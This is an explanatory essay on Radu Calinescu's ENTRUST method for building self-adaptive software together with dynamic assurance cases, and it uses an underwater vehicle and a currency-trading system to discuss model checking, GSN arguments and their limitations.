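# Radu Calinescu's work on dynamic assurance cases for self-adaptive software

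## Why software that changes itself needs an assurance case that changes too

Self-adaptive software changes its own parameters or architecture while it runs, in response to events such as a failed component or a jump in workload. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements in a stated environment; engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Developers of critical software for nuclear plants, medical devices, air traffic control and defence increasingly have to produce one. An assurance case justifies a particular configuration of the system's adjustable parameters and components, but self-adaptive software changes its configuration in operation, so the case may no longer describe the running system soon after deployment.

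A dynamic assurance case is meant to stay current with the software by changing its evidence or argument while the system operates. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) describes ENTRUST, a method for developing self-adaptive software together with its dynamic assurance case. Engineers write as much of the argument as they can before deployment and mark the gaps, which the software fills each time it reconfigures itself.

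### Software that reconfigures itself

Why would software need to change its own configuration at all? Calinescu, Ghezzi, Kwiatkowska and Mirandola (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, answer with a relation they take from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson:

S, D ⊨ R

Here S is the specification of the software, D is the set of assumptions about the environment, and R is the set of requirements. R must hold whenever S and D both hold. The example is a medical-assistance system that sends a patient's data to an analysis service and then, depending on the result, changes the patient's drugs, calls an alarm service or does nothing. S describes that sequence. D contains the failure rates and costs of the services, and R includes an upper limit on the probability that a given sequence of calls fails.

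The relation can break after release because the program does not match S, because R never captured what the users wanted, or because the environment no longer matches D. Developers usually fix this through maintenance, by changing the software, testing it again and redeploying it. A system that has to run continuously can't be maintained this way. Self-adaptive software handles changes in D by itself, changing S so that R still follows.

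It does so with a controller outside the existing software or vehicle (the controlled system), which it observes through sensors and changes through effectors. The controller repeats four steps, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, whose initials give the MAPE loop its name. Suppose the medical system's alarm service begins to fail more often. The monitoring step revises the failure rate in D. The analysis step finds that the system no longer stays under the ceiling in R and looks for a configuration that would, perhaps one with another supplier's alarm service. The planning step works out the order of the changes, and the execution step makes them. The change benefits the patient, but any evidence in the assurance case about the old alarm service no longer applies to the system.

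### What an assurance case looks like

The British defence standard on safety management asks for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", supported by a body of evidence. An assurance case must therefore show how each piece of evidence, such as a test report, bears on the claim. Many engineers draw this reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram notation in which goals are claims, strategies are reasoning steps that split a goal into smaller ones, and solutions are items of evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a step. An argument can also cite a claim that is supported in a separate module, called an away goal, which keeps large diagrams readable.

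Calinescu and colleagues give a small example for the software of a heating system. The top goal is that the heating system is safe. A strategy splits it by function, and the context lists two functions, control and monitoring. Three goals follow:

- The control function is safe, with simulation results as the solution.
- The monitoring function is safe, with test results as the solution.
- The functions are independent of each other, with a formal proof as the solution.

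The last goal is easy to leave out, but without it the safety of the parts would not establish the safety of the whole, because two functions that are each safe alone can be dangerous together.

Replacing the heating-specific details of this argument with placeholders in curly brackets gives an argument pattern, a reusable GSN argument: {System X} is safe, because each {Function Y} in the {list of system functions} is safe. The goal about functions repeats for each function in the list. The pattern also includes a choice that does not appear in the finished heating argument, since the engineer may show either that the functions are independent or that their interactions are harmless. GSN marks a placeholder that still needs a concrete value as uninstantiated, and a goal that still needs support as undeveloped, so an assessor can see from the diagram what is missing. ENTRUST depends on these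 two marks because they let engineers deploy a system with an argument that is openly incomplete.

If a temperature sensor fails and the heating system replaces its control algorithm in response, the diagram stays the same. Every goal still has its solution underneath, but nothing in the diagram shows that the simulation results are for an algorithm that is no longer running.

In the traditional view of assurance, as *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises it, a case establishes enough confidence to approve a system for service, and if the argument needs updating after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. Ewen Denney, who works on safety assurance at NASA's Ames Research Center, objects to treating approval as the end. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), he describes the safety case as "an active document you use to govern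 your activities". He seems clearly right about self-adaptive software. When D changes and the software changes S in response, the old argument may have been sound for the old configuration, so replacing it doesn't mean it was wrong from the start.

For a system with a few settings and a well-understood environment, it is probably better to write a single argument that covers every configuration in advance, since people can then review the whole case without time pressure. This does not work when the evidence depends on quantities that nobody knows before deployment, such as how reliable a supplier's service will be on a given afternoon. Before deployment, ENTRUST therefore settles whatever does not depend on such quantities, and it leaves the rest to run time.

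### Two kinds of model checking

In the published version of ENTRUST, most of the evidence that a machine can produce on its own within seconds comes from model checking. In its ordinary form, model checking establishes that a property holds in every reachable state of a model. An engineer describes the system as states and transitions between them, and writes the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always or eventually happens. A program then explores the states systematically. A typical property for a controller is freedom from deadlock, which means that the controller never reaches a state from which it cannot proceed. Testing samples a finite number of runs, whereas model checking covers all of them, but only for the model. Showing that the running program behaves like the model requires separate evidence.

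Probabilistic model checking analyses models whose behaviour is partly random. It computes a probability or an expected value and compares it with a required bound. The simplest useful model is a Markov chain with two states, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the present state. Suppose a wireless temperature sensor is either connected or disconnected. Each minute, a connected sensor drops out with probability 0.02, and a disconnected one reconnects with probability 0.5. The probability that a connected sensor stays connected for the next ten minutes is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so it meets a requirement of at least 0.8. If the dropout probability rises to 0.03, the probability of staying connected falls to 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, and the requirement fails. An ordinary model checker used to check whether the sensor can ever drop out would give the same result in both cases,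 because the states and the transitions between them are the same. Self-adaptive software often has to respond to small changes in numbers like these.

### The work that ENTRUST joins

Radu Calinescu is Professor of Computer Science at the University of York. According to his home page, *Radu Calinescu*, he leads a research team there on trustworthy adaptive and autonomous systems. His staff profile, *Prof Radu Calinescu*, lists a doctorate from Oxford, posts at Oxford and Aston, and a move to York in 2012. He works on formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify and check software, and applies them mainly to systems that adapt. He wrote the ENTRUST paper with five colleagues, several of whom already had an established line of research.

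Researchers who wanted guarantees about self-adaptation had mostly built formal models of what the controller knows. In *ActivFORMS*, M. Usman Iftikhar and Danny Weyns (2014) formally verified the control loop itself. According to Linnaeus University's *ActivFORMS* page, the engineer models the loop's four steps as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and checks them with a tool called Uppaal. A virtual machine then executes the checked models directly, which avoids the errors a programmer could introduce by translating them into code. The guarantee still depends on the virtual machine running the models correctly. Iftikhar and Weyns check this in *Test Suite ActivFORMS Virtual Machine* with a finite set of tests, rather than the exhaustive checking they apply to the models.

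A feedback loop can be free of deadlock, carry out every plan it makes and still choose a bad configuration. In their survey of earlier research, Calinescu and colleagues list evidence from ActivFORMS about the controller's platform and functions, but none about the controller's individual decisions at run time. This may be slightly unfair, since Linnaeus University says ActivFORMS also continuously verifies the adaptation goals during operation. Either way, ActivFORMS did not include an assurance argument.

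Calinescu's own contribution was verification at run time. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argued that checking a system before release cannot suffice when D keeps changing, and proposed running a probabilistic model checker inside the MAPE loop. Monitoring updates the probabilities in a Markov model, the checker tests the requirements against the updated model, and if one fails the checker helps to find a configuration that satisfies them all. In the medical example, the probability that a request for analysis leads to a failed alarm is

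P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

where y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is that of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the chance that a successful analysis calls for an alarm. With y at 0.01 and x at 0.02, P is about 0.0024. Should x rise to 0.05, P rises to about 0.0059, and a ceiling of, say, 0.004 would no longer hold. The controller can discover this before any analysis has led to a failed alarm. Patients also call the alarm service directly, and failures of those calls are enough to raise the estimate of x.

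Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues reported that the verification overheads were acceptable for small and medium-sized systems, but that larger ones would need faster algorithms. One such algorithm, by Filieri and colleagues, derives formulas like the one above once, in advance, so that the running system only has to put in new numbers. Another, by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, rechecks only the parts of a model that a change affects, which cut verification time by up to a factor of a hundred.

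Run-time verification provided no assurance about anything outside the calculation. If the monitoring step hangs, the checker never runs, and if the execution step skips part of a plan, the checker has approved a configuration that the system is not using. The 2012 article also contained no assurance argument, and a regulator can make little use of a probability of 0.0024 until somebody has connected it to a claim about the system.

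Ibrahim Habli supplied the link to assurance cases. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed keeping a safety case current throughout a system's life, and gave an example from aviation. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* later described the aim as re-evaluating at run time whether the safety assumptions made at design time still hold. Calinescu and colleagues take five principles from the 2015 work: continuity (evidence keeps arriving), updatability (the argument can be changed), proactivity (engineers identify in advance what the argument depends on), automation (machines do the routine work) and formality (the argument has a formal structure).

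Denney, Pai and Habli proposed principles and a life cycle and identified what a formal version would need, but they did not supply a way to generate new evidence when a system reconfigures itself. Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Denney and Pai were still proposing a new framework for linking safety measurements to the contents of a safety case, in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications as scarce.

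Verified loops give reason to trust the procedure, run-time verification gives reason to trust each decision, and the dynamic safety case brings both kinds of evidence together for an assessor to weigh. To combine these three lines of work, Calinescu and colleagues extended the ActivFORMS controller so that it calls a probabilistic model checker, listed general properties that every ENTRUST controller must satisfy, and devised what they describe as the first GSN argument pattern for self-adaptive systems.

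### The seven stages

ENTRUST has five stages before deployment and two at run time. In stage 1 engineers model the controller, the controlled system and its environment, leaving unknown quantities open. In stage 2 they verify the controller models, including the controller's ability to switch to a predefined failsafe configuration when it finds no acceptable alternative in time. In stage 3 they fill in the parts of the argument pattern for which they have evidence. They assemble the controller in stage 4, then install and start the whole system in stage 5. In stage 6 the MAPE loop replaces the unknowns with observed values, selects a configuration and keeps the verification results. In stage 7 the controller puts those results into the remaining placeholders, which completes the assurance case for the configuration now in use. Calinescu and colleagues, who tried the method on an unmanned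 underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system, call it the first end-to-end methodology for engineering self-adaptive software together with its assurance case. They base this claim on their own survey, in which every earlier approach covers some of the evidence but none produces an assurance argument. However, the method applies only to systems built around a MAPE loop, and it assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are already correct, so an assessor needs separate arguments for both.

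## Before deployment: building the controller and the partial argument

### The underwater vehicle

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with an unmanned underwater vehicle that gathers data along a stretch of ocean. It carries several sensors that measure the same thing, such as salinity or temperature. Each sensor has its own measurement rate, which can drop without warning. Operators can't stay in contact with the vehicle during a mission, so it has to cope with a failing sensor by itself. The controller can switch sensors on or off and change the vehicle's speed. A faster vehicle finishes sooner but has less time to measure each metre. Speed also affects the probability that a measurement is accurate enough to use.

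The vehicle has four requirements:

- R1 (throughput): it takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres.
- R2 (energy): its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- R3 (cost): among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, it uses one that minimises w₁E + w₂/speed. E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres, and engineers set the weights w₁ and w₂ to trade battery use against mission time.
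- R4 (failsafe): if the controller has not found a configuration that meets R1 to R3 within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the speed must drop to zero.

R1 and R2 conflict, because extra sensors produce more measurements but use more energy. R4 limits how far the vehicle can travel without adequate data. At 5 metres per second, for example, the vehicle travels 10 metres during a 2-second search. It then stops and waits until its sensors recover or an operator sends new instructions. The article labels R4 "safety", while the ENTRUST project website calls it "failsafe". "Failsafe" seems the better word, because a vehicle that stops in a shipping lane has met R4 but may still be in danger.

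### Stage 1: models with gaps in them

Engineers first model the controller as four timed automata, one for each step of the MAPE loop. ENTRUST supplies templates that contain the states and signals common to all such loops. The engineers choose a version in which either a sensor signal or an internal clock wakes the monitor. They then fill in the real signal names, write the short decision-making functions, and design the inner workings of the planner and executor.

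The vehicle uses the version that responds to signals. When a new measurement rate arrives, the monitor checks whether the change is large enough to need analysis. If it is, the analyser uses the probabilistic model checker to find which configurations meet R1 and R2, and picks the one with the lowest cost. If no configuration meets both, or if the model checking takes longer than 2 seconds, it picks zero speed. The planner then lists the necessary steps in a fixed order, first switching on any extra sensors, then switching off those no longer needed, and finally adjusting the speed. The executor sends the matching commands to the vehicle.

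I would expect most mistakes in the short functions, and the templates can still look correct when one of these functions is wrong. For example, if the monitor ignores any drop in rate smaller than 30%, a sensor that loses a quarter of its rate might push the vehicle below R1 without triggering an analysis. An assessor should ask for the threshold and for a calculation that justifies it against R1, because a threshold without one is probably a guess.

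Engineers also have to model the sensors, which they do from scratch. They model each sensor as a continuous-time Markov chain, which the manual for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker in ENTRUST, recommends when the delays between events are exponentially distributed, meaning that short delays are common and long ones rare. A sensor that is on takes an average of r measurements per second, each accurate with probability p. The model keeps two running totals, which PRISM calls rewards. One counts accurate measurements, and the other adds up the energy used by all measurements, accurate or not, and by switching the sensor on or off. The model of the whole vehicle runs the sensor models in parallel, and its measurement rates are left unspecified until the controller observes them at run time.

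The first two requirements then become formulas about these totals:

R1: R^measure ≥ 20 [C ≤ 10/sp]

R2: R^energy ≤ 120 [C ≤ 10/sp]

Here sp is the speed, so 10/sp is the time in seconds the vehicle takes to cover 10 metres, and C marks a total accumulated over that time. In words, the expected number of accurate measurements over 10 metres is at least 20, and the expected energy use is at most 120 joules. As PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains, these queries concern expected values, so they put no limit on any individual stretch of 10 metres.

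The difference is large. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres in 5 seconds. If its single sensor makes 5 measurements per second and 80% of them are accurate, it makes 25 measurements in that stretch, of which 20 are accurate on average, so the formula for R1 just holds. If measuring is the only step that takes time, the number of accurate measurements follows a Poisson distribution, and about 47% of stretches will have fewer than 20. Slowing to 1.6 metres per second raises the average to 25, but about 13% of stretches still fall short. Engineers who need 20 accurate measurements in nearly every stretch have to bound a probability instead, for instance by requiring that a stretch reaches 20 with probability at least 0.95. An assessor can catch the problem by checking whether a requirement says "every" while its formula bounds only an average.

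The vehicle's monitor handles only one sensor signal, a new measurement rate. If the engineers' figures for the accuracy probability p at each speed are too optimistic, this loop will not correct them during the mission.

### Stage 2: checking the controller

Engineers then use Uppaal to check the controller models against nine generic properties, a list that Calinescu and colleagues say is not exhaustive. The properties fall into four groups according to the kind of failure they rule out.

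| Failure | Properties that rule it out |
|---|---|
| The controller gets stuck | P1: no deadlock |
| One step calls for the next, which never does its work | P2: monitor to analyser; P3: analyser to planner; P4: planner to executor |
| A step starts and never finishes | P5: monitor; P6: analyser; P7: planner; P8: executor |
| The controller reconfigures for no reason | P9: whenever it adapts, the new configuration differs from the current one |

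P2 to P8 all have the form A□(p → A◇q), which applies to every possible run of the model. Uppaal's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* paraphrases this form as "if p then eventually q".

Checking these properties, even the ones that look obvious, tests the functions engineers have added to the templates. Weyns and Iftikhar give this reason for a similar list in a 2019 account of ActivFORMS from Linnaeus University. The vehicle's planner, for instance, uses a counter to go through the sensors one by one. If an engineer forgot to advance the counter, the planner would never get past the first sensor, and P7 would fail.

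The checks miss other mistakes. As worded, P3 requires the controller to eventually assemble a plan whenever the system violates its requirements, but the formula starts from the state that the analyser enters after it has decided to adapt. A controller that overlooks the violation never enters that state, so it satisfies the formula. The monitor with the 30% threshold could pass all nine checks for the same reason. Weyns and Iftikhar's property for a health-assistance system is a better model because it starts from the failure rate itself. If the rate exceeds the limit, the analyser must conclude that adaptation is needed. I think an assessor should ask for an equivalent property for the vehicle.

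The checks also need stand-ins for the sensors, the probabilistic model checker and the effectors, which are all outside the controller. According to the Linnaeus University account, the guarantees cover only the paths that the stand-ins exercise. A property of the form "if p then eventually q" is automatically true when p never happens. For example, if no stand-in for the model checker ever took longer than 2 seconds, a property about the time limit would pass without being tested. Calinescu and colleagues report that their stand-ins together exercised every path through the vehicle's controller. Engineers can support such a report with Uppaal queries that check whether each important state can be reached, and an assessor should expect to see those queries alongside the nine properties.

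Timing faults in a model can cause similar trouble. Gómez (2006) warns that Uppaal's results may be invalid if the model contains timelocks, where time cannot advance, or Zeno runs, where infinitely many actions occur in a finite time. If time in the vehicle's model could not advance beyond 2 seconds, the failsafe branch would never run.

R4 needs a property of its own:

A□ (Analyzer.Analyse ∧ Analyzer.time > 2 → A◇ Planner.Plan ∧ newConfig.speed == 0)

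That is, whenever the analyser is in its analysis state and its clock has passed 2 seconds, the planner will eventually be planning for a configuration with zero speed. This is weaker than the English wording of R4. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a controller that began planning the stop an hour later would satisfy the formula. The formula also requires only that planning begin. P7 and P4 cover finishing and executing the plan, but they have no deadlines either. The property appears to cover only the case where time runs out. If the check finishes after one second and finds no acceptable configuration, the vehicle's stop depends on the analyser's own function rather than on this property.

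Verification tools can check deadlines. Lecture slides from Aalborg University (2010) distinguish "leads to" from "leads to within t", and an engineer could write R4 in the second form. The value of t would have to allow for the search, the planning, the commands and the time the vehicle takes to slow down. Calinescu and colleagues leave the real-time aspects of reaching a new configuration to other assurance work. That is defensible, but an assessor who sees "R4 verified" should ask how many seconds pass before the vehicle stops.

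Checking a controller takes little processor time. For a vehicle with three sensors and for the currency-trading system, Uppaal typically needed several minutes per generic property, and always less than 12. Engineers have to repeat the checks for each new controller. The parts they add are much larger than the templates, so checking the templates once and for all would save almost nothing.

In an earlier draft, Calinescu and colleagues made evidence about failsafe modes optional at this stage, but the accepted version requires it. This evidence gives the system at least a minimal assurance case if the controller fails to produce evidence for the other requirements at run time.

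### Stage 3: filling in what is already known

Engineers now take the ENTRUST argument pattern and fill in what they can by hand. The pattern's top goal, ReqsSatisfied, is that the system satisfies its formalised requirements. Two goals support it. ReqsConfiguration is that the current configuration meets the requirements, and Reconfig is that the controller will restore compliance by reconfiguring the system when something changes.

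The argument splits by requirement below ReqsConfiguration. R1Achieved depends on R1Verified, which needs a model-checking result for the current configuration. It also depends on the away goal ReqsPreservedByPlatform, the claim that the vehicle correctly carries out the commands it receives. The arguments for R2 and R3 have the same structure. Another away goal, NoErroneousBehaviour, covers errors that a new configuration might introduce. The argument in its module is that the requirements address the relevant ways the system can fail and that the engineering has not added errors.

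When the vehicle is ready to deploy, the parts of the argument stand as follows.

| Part of the argument | State before deployment | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R4Verified | Filled | Uppaal's result for the R4 formula |
| Reconfig | Filled | Uppaal's results for the controller and its failsafe property |
| NoControllerError | Filled | The same checks, plus tests of the software that runs the controller |
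| R1Verified, R2Verified, R3Verified | Waiting | Probabilistic model checking at run time |
| {current configuration} | Waiting | The controller's choice at run time |
| FMsIdentified, ReqsDerived | Left to other work | Analysis of how the system can fail, and of whether the requirements are the right ones |
| ReqsPreservedByPlatform, ControlledSystem | Left to other work | Assurance of the vehicle itself |
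| SuitableSoftEngProcess | Left to other work | Evidence of a sound engineering process |

R4's evidence applies to any configuration, but its branch also includes the away goal ReqsPreservedByPlatform. Uppaal can establish that the controller plans for zero speed, but showing that the vehicle stops requires evidence about the vehicle itself. At this stage, it is easy to mistake an away goal for a supported claim because its box names a module. An assessor should ask to see each module, since a claim whose module is missing has no support yet.

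Two parts of NoErroneousBehaviour look weak to me. The first is the goal that the ENTRUST methodology does not introduce errors. The evidence offered for it is the methodology itself, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A record of faults found in projects that used the method would be more convincing. The second is the accuracy of the Markov models, which falls under SuitableSoftEngProcess, one of the modules left to other work. Every result for R1 to R3 depends on those models, so I would prefer a separate goal for their accuracy, where an assessor could not miss it.

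An engineer who fills in the argument by hand can also attach a result from an old version of a model. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) automates some of this work by using templates to turn structured requirements into formal properties, then converting the verification results into evidence for the assurance case. The traceable links should make outdated results easier to find, but they would not fix R4 unless the template required the engineer to state a deadline.

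A related limitation is that engineers who change the controller after release have to return to the models and repeat the checks. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites ENTRUST for combining verification before deployment and at run time, and proposes a framework that also includes structured updates as a system evolves.

### Stage 4: running the models

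The controller so far exists only as models. Engineers can either generate code from them with a trusted compiler, which requires evidence that the translation preserves the properties checked in Uppaal, or run the models directly, as ActivFORMS does. Calinescu and colleagues chose direct execution for their own version of the method, using an interpreter they call a trusted virtual machine. According to the ENTRUST code repository, this interpreter is the one from ActivFORMS.

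Engineers can reuse the evidence for the interpreter in every project. "Trusted" means well tested, not proved correct, so a fault that the tests missed would be present in every system that uses the interpreter. I still think interpretation is the better choice, since a team building one vehicle is unlikely to test its own code generator as thoroughly. If a controller fault could kill people, an assessor might reasonably ask for more than tests.

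A wrong interpreter setting could invalidate the work on R4 without changing any Uppaal result. Models measure time in abstract units, and according to the Linnaeus University account, the developer must set the real duration of one unit before starting the interpreter. If someone set it to 10 seconds instead of 1, the limit of 2 units in the vehicle's model would become 20 seconds. An assessor can compare the setting with the model in a minute, or time the failsafe on the assembled system.

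Engineers also write Java classes that connect the controller to the sensors, the effectors and PRISM. Uppaal does not check these classes. During the checks in stage 2, the stand-in for the effectors accepted every command, so the results would not have revealed a class that switched off the wrong sensor. The connections need separate tests, ideally at least one for each signal that passes between the controller and the vehicle.

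### Stage 5: starting from a standstill

Calinescu and colleagues installed the controller and a simulated three-sensor vehicle on a computer similar to those carried by mid-range underwater vehicles. They set the starting configuration to (0, 0, 0, 0), with all three sensors off and the speed at zero.

Until the MAPE loop has run once, the system behaves like ordinary software, and the dynamic assurance case has no results for R1 to R3. Engineers therefore need a separate argument that the starting configuration is suitable. This argument is much easier to make if the vehicle starts stationary, because it then already satisfies R4 and does not travel without adequate measurements. The currency-trading system similarly starts with its order service bypassed so that it cannot trade.

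Calinescu and colleagues recommend a failsafe start wherever one is possible. Where it isn't, engineers must make the MAPE loop run as part of start-up, so that the controller selects a configuration that meets the requirements before normal operation begins. A configuration that worked well in trials may no longer meet them, because the sensors may have degraded since then, and a vehicle that started with it would be relying on old evidence. An assessor can check the log to confirm that the first movement came after the first completed analysis.

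## At run time: choosing a configuration and completing the argument

### One sensor slows down

Suppose the underwater vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on and sensor 1 off, a configuration that Calinescu and colleagues write as (0, 1, 1, 2.8). Sensor 1 can take 5 measurements per second, and the other two can take 4 each. Then sensor 3's rate drops to 1 measurement per second.

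A calculation by hand, which does not appear in the article, shows why the vehicle can't carry on as it is. These are the measurements it takes over 10 metres, accurate or not:

Before the failure: (4 + 4) × 10/2.8 ≈ 28.6

After the failure: (4 + 1) × 10/2.8 ≈ 17.9

R1 requires 20 accurate measurements, so 17.9 measurements would be too few even if all were accurate. With sensors 1 and 2 in use at 3.2 metres per second, the raw count is (5 + 4) × 10/3.2 ≈ 28.1, and R1 holds if at least 71% of those are accurate. The model checker calculated 21 accurate measurements for this configuration, or about 75%. An assessor can work out the raw count for any configuration in a minute, and a reported result higher than that count must be wrong.

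The controller chooses a configuration by exhaustive search. Once the monitor has detected the new rate, the analyser puts it into the sensor models and uses PRISM to check 147 configurations, covering the seven combinations with at least one sensor on, each at 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. It discards every configuration that breaks R1 or R2 and calculates the cost of the rest, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 200. With these weights, going at 3.2 metres per second instead of 2.1 lowers the cost as much as saving about 33 joules over 10 metres. The lowest-cost configuration is (1, 1, 0, 3.2). By hand calculation, its measurements use about 77 joules, and switching sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off adds 11, for a total of about 88, well under the limit of 120.

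"Cheapest" here means the cheapest of the 147 configurations. If the 21 speeds are evenly spaced, they are 0.2 metres per second apart, and a speed in between might be slightly cheaper. The difference hardly matters for a survey vehicle. But in other runs the controller picked 2.1 and 3.1 metres per second, which don't fit that spacing, so an assessor should check which set of speeds the controller chose from in each reported result.

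The planner then switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and raises the speed, in that order. If the vehicle sped up first, it would briefly take only about 15.6 measurements per 10 metres, until sensor 1 came on.

Sometimes no configuration meets the requirements. If R1 required more than 50 measurements, for example, none of the 147 configurations would meet both R1 and R2. The controller would then set the speed to zero and record the model-checking results that show why. Without that record, an auditor could not tell whether no configuration was acceptable or the controller ran out of time to find one.

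### Filling the gaps in the argument

In stage 7 the controller puts the new configuration and its results into the argument that the engineers left incomplete.

| Element | Before deployment | After sensor 3 slows down |
|---|---|---|
| ConfigDef (context) | {current configuration} | (1, 1, 0, 3.2) |
| R1Verified and its solution, R1Result | No result | 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres |
| R2Achieved, R3Achieved | No results | Results for energy and cost |
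| R4Result | Uppaal's result for the failsafe | Unchanged |
| CtrlVerResult, under Reconfig | Uppaal's results for the controller | Unchanged |
| ReqsPreservedByPlatform | Cites a separate module | Names the new configuration, cites the same module |

Only a few solutions receive new evidence. Most edits are small and add the new configuration to goals, contexts and the strategy.

In the last row, the claim is now that the vehicle correctly implements (1, 1, 0, 3.2), but the supporting module dates from before deployment, when nobody knew that the controller would choose this configuration. An assessor should check that the module covers every configuration the controller can select, since nothing will be added to it at run time.

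R4 has a smaller problem. Its goal covers "any configuration" before deployment but names only (1, 1, 0, 3.2) in the completed diagram. The broader wording is better because R4 matters most when the vehicle has to leave its current configuration.

The stored argument is also out of date for a short period. From the moment sensor 3 slows down until the new configuration is in place, R1 is still marked as verified for (0, 1, 1, 2.8) in the latest version, which is no longer true. The pattern allows for this through its separate Reconfig goal. To find out what was true at a particular second, an auditor therefore needs the times of both the sensor's signal and the new version.

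The controller stores each version of the argument, with its evidence, in a knowledge repository. Calinescu and colleagues say that decision makers and auditors can use these versions to examine the present and earlier cases, and that operators of human-supervised systems can use them to endorse major reconfigurations. They cite British rules that allowed unmanned aircraft of up to 20 kilograms to adapt some functions by themselves as long as they stayed within an operator's sight.

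Auditing looks like the more practical use. Nobody can read and approve an assurance case within 2 seconds, so a supervised system would have to wait in its failsafe configuration for a decision. The underwater vehicle is out of contact during its mission, so it could not get approval at all. For auditing, the repository should also hold the sensor rates, model version and cost weights behind each decision. If the only copy is on board and the vehicle is lost, investigators will not have this evidence about the cause.

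### The currency-trading system

The second test system comes from an unnamed European foreign exchange broker. It combines six services: market watch, technical analysis, fundamental analysis, alarm, order and notification. In one mode, it watches exchange rates and trades automatically when they meet a customer's objectives. In the other, it assesses a country's economic outlook and the customer decides whether to trade.

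Each service has two interchangeable suppliers, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations. A run through the workflow must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and take at most 5 seconds of service time. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, the controller minimises a weighted sum of price and time. If it finds none within 2 seconds of a change, it bypasses the order service so that the system can't trade on stale data.

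The reconfiguration that the article describes in detail follows a supplier's recovery rather than a failure. The system had switched to a more expensive market-watch supplier after the cheaper one became unreliable. When the cheaper supplier recovers, with a reliability of 0.976, the controller checks all 64 configurations and switches back to it. The controller also replaces the alarm supplier, although neither alarm supplier has changed. The choices interact because the limits apply to the whole workflow, so choosing each service separately could miss the better combination.

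Both replacements are cheaper and less reliable than the services they replace. The old configuration still met the limits on reliability and time, so the controller gave up some reliability to save money. The new configuration completes successfully with probability 0.926, which is above 0.9, and the argument is complete again. A broker would probably be happy with that tradeoff. In a medical system, an assessor might want a rule against reconfiguring just to save money while the current configuration is still acceptable.

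### Does an update mean the argument was wrong?

Calinescu and colleagues conclude that their assurance cases satisfy the five principles set out in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. In their view, the cases meet the principles of continuity and updatability because the controller renews R1Result at run time, and proactivity because ConfigDef identifies in advance the parameters that the evidence depends on. They also claim automation, because the controller produces the run-time evidence without human help, and formality, because the argument follows the GSN standard.

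The case for formality is the weakest because GSN defines how the symbols connect but leaves the claims inside them in ordinary English. A program can't determine from the diagram alone whether "21" supports R1Verified. Updatability also holds in a narrow sense, since the evidence changes within a fixed argument structure.

That narrowness helps to answer the traditional view that an argument that needs updating was invalid from the start. Denney and colleagues do not share this view, and their 2023 slides propose updates both during and between missions. The view is still a serious objection in the case of a vehicle that changes configuration six times in 35 simulated minutes during its main test.

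ENTRUST can handle changes the engineers planned for. The original argument already included the claim that the controller would respond when a sensor's rate changed, and a marked place for the new result. When sensor 3 slows down and the controller fills that place, the argument is working as intended.

The reply fails for other changes. Suppose silt covers sensor 2, which still takes as many measurements as before, but fewer accurate ones. Since the controller monitors only the measurement rates, R1Result would stay at 21 even though the vehicle was taking fewer than 20 accurate measurements. To correct this, engineers would have to add a signal, change the model and revisit the claim that they had identified the relevant failures. The traditional view is right in this case, because that claim was false from the start.

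An assessor can therefore check whether an update did anything other than fill a placeholder. Controllers can fill placeholders, but people should review every other change. Denney and Pai similarly expect that software could make some changes to a safety case, while other changes would create tasks for people. For those tasks, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a tool-supported process for working out how a challenge to a safety case affects the rest of the argument.

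Denney and Pai have a different criticism of measurement-based approaches, among which they cite ENTRUST. They say these approaches can indicate which parts of an argument no longer hold, but do not state explicitly how much the risk has changed. In the currency-trading system, for example, the argument is complete before and after the reconfiguration, so a reader who looks only at the claims would not notice that reliability has fallen. A simple improvement would be to show the margin beside each result, together with the margin in the previous version.

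### How the controllers performed

Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle for 2,100 seconds of simulated time and made its sensors fail and recover. They compared the controller's choices with a fixed configuration that always keeps sensors 2 and 3 on and the speed at 2.8 metres per second.

| Change | Controller's choice | Accurate measurements per 10 metres with the fixed configuration |
|---|---|---|
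| Sensor 3 degrades | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| Sensor 2 degrades | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 both degrade | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s | 7 |

The fixed vehicle misses the required 20 every time. Leaving all three sensors on would not solve the problem, because the sensors would use too much energy when healthy. At 2.5 metres per second, for instance, their measurements alone would use 132 joules per 10 metres by hand calculation.

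After each recovery the controller returned to its original configuration. A sensor that is off gives no readings, so the controller has to switch degraded sensors on briefly to test whether they have recovered. Switching sensors 2 and 3 on and off again uses 15.5 joules, before they take any measurements. Using sensor 1 alone at 2.1 metres per second leaves spare energy, but an assessor should check that the evidence for R2 includes these tests.

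The comparison shows that adapting is better than not adapting, but not that a vehicle needs a probabilistic model checker to do it. A simple rule such as "if a sensor fails, switch on the spare and slow down" might also have coped with these three failures, and comparing against such a rule would have been more informative.

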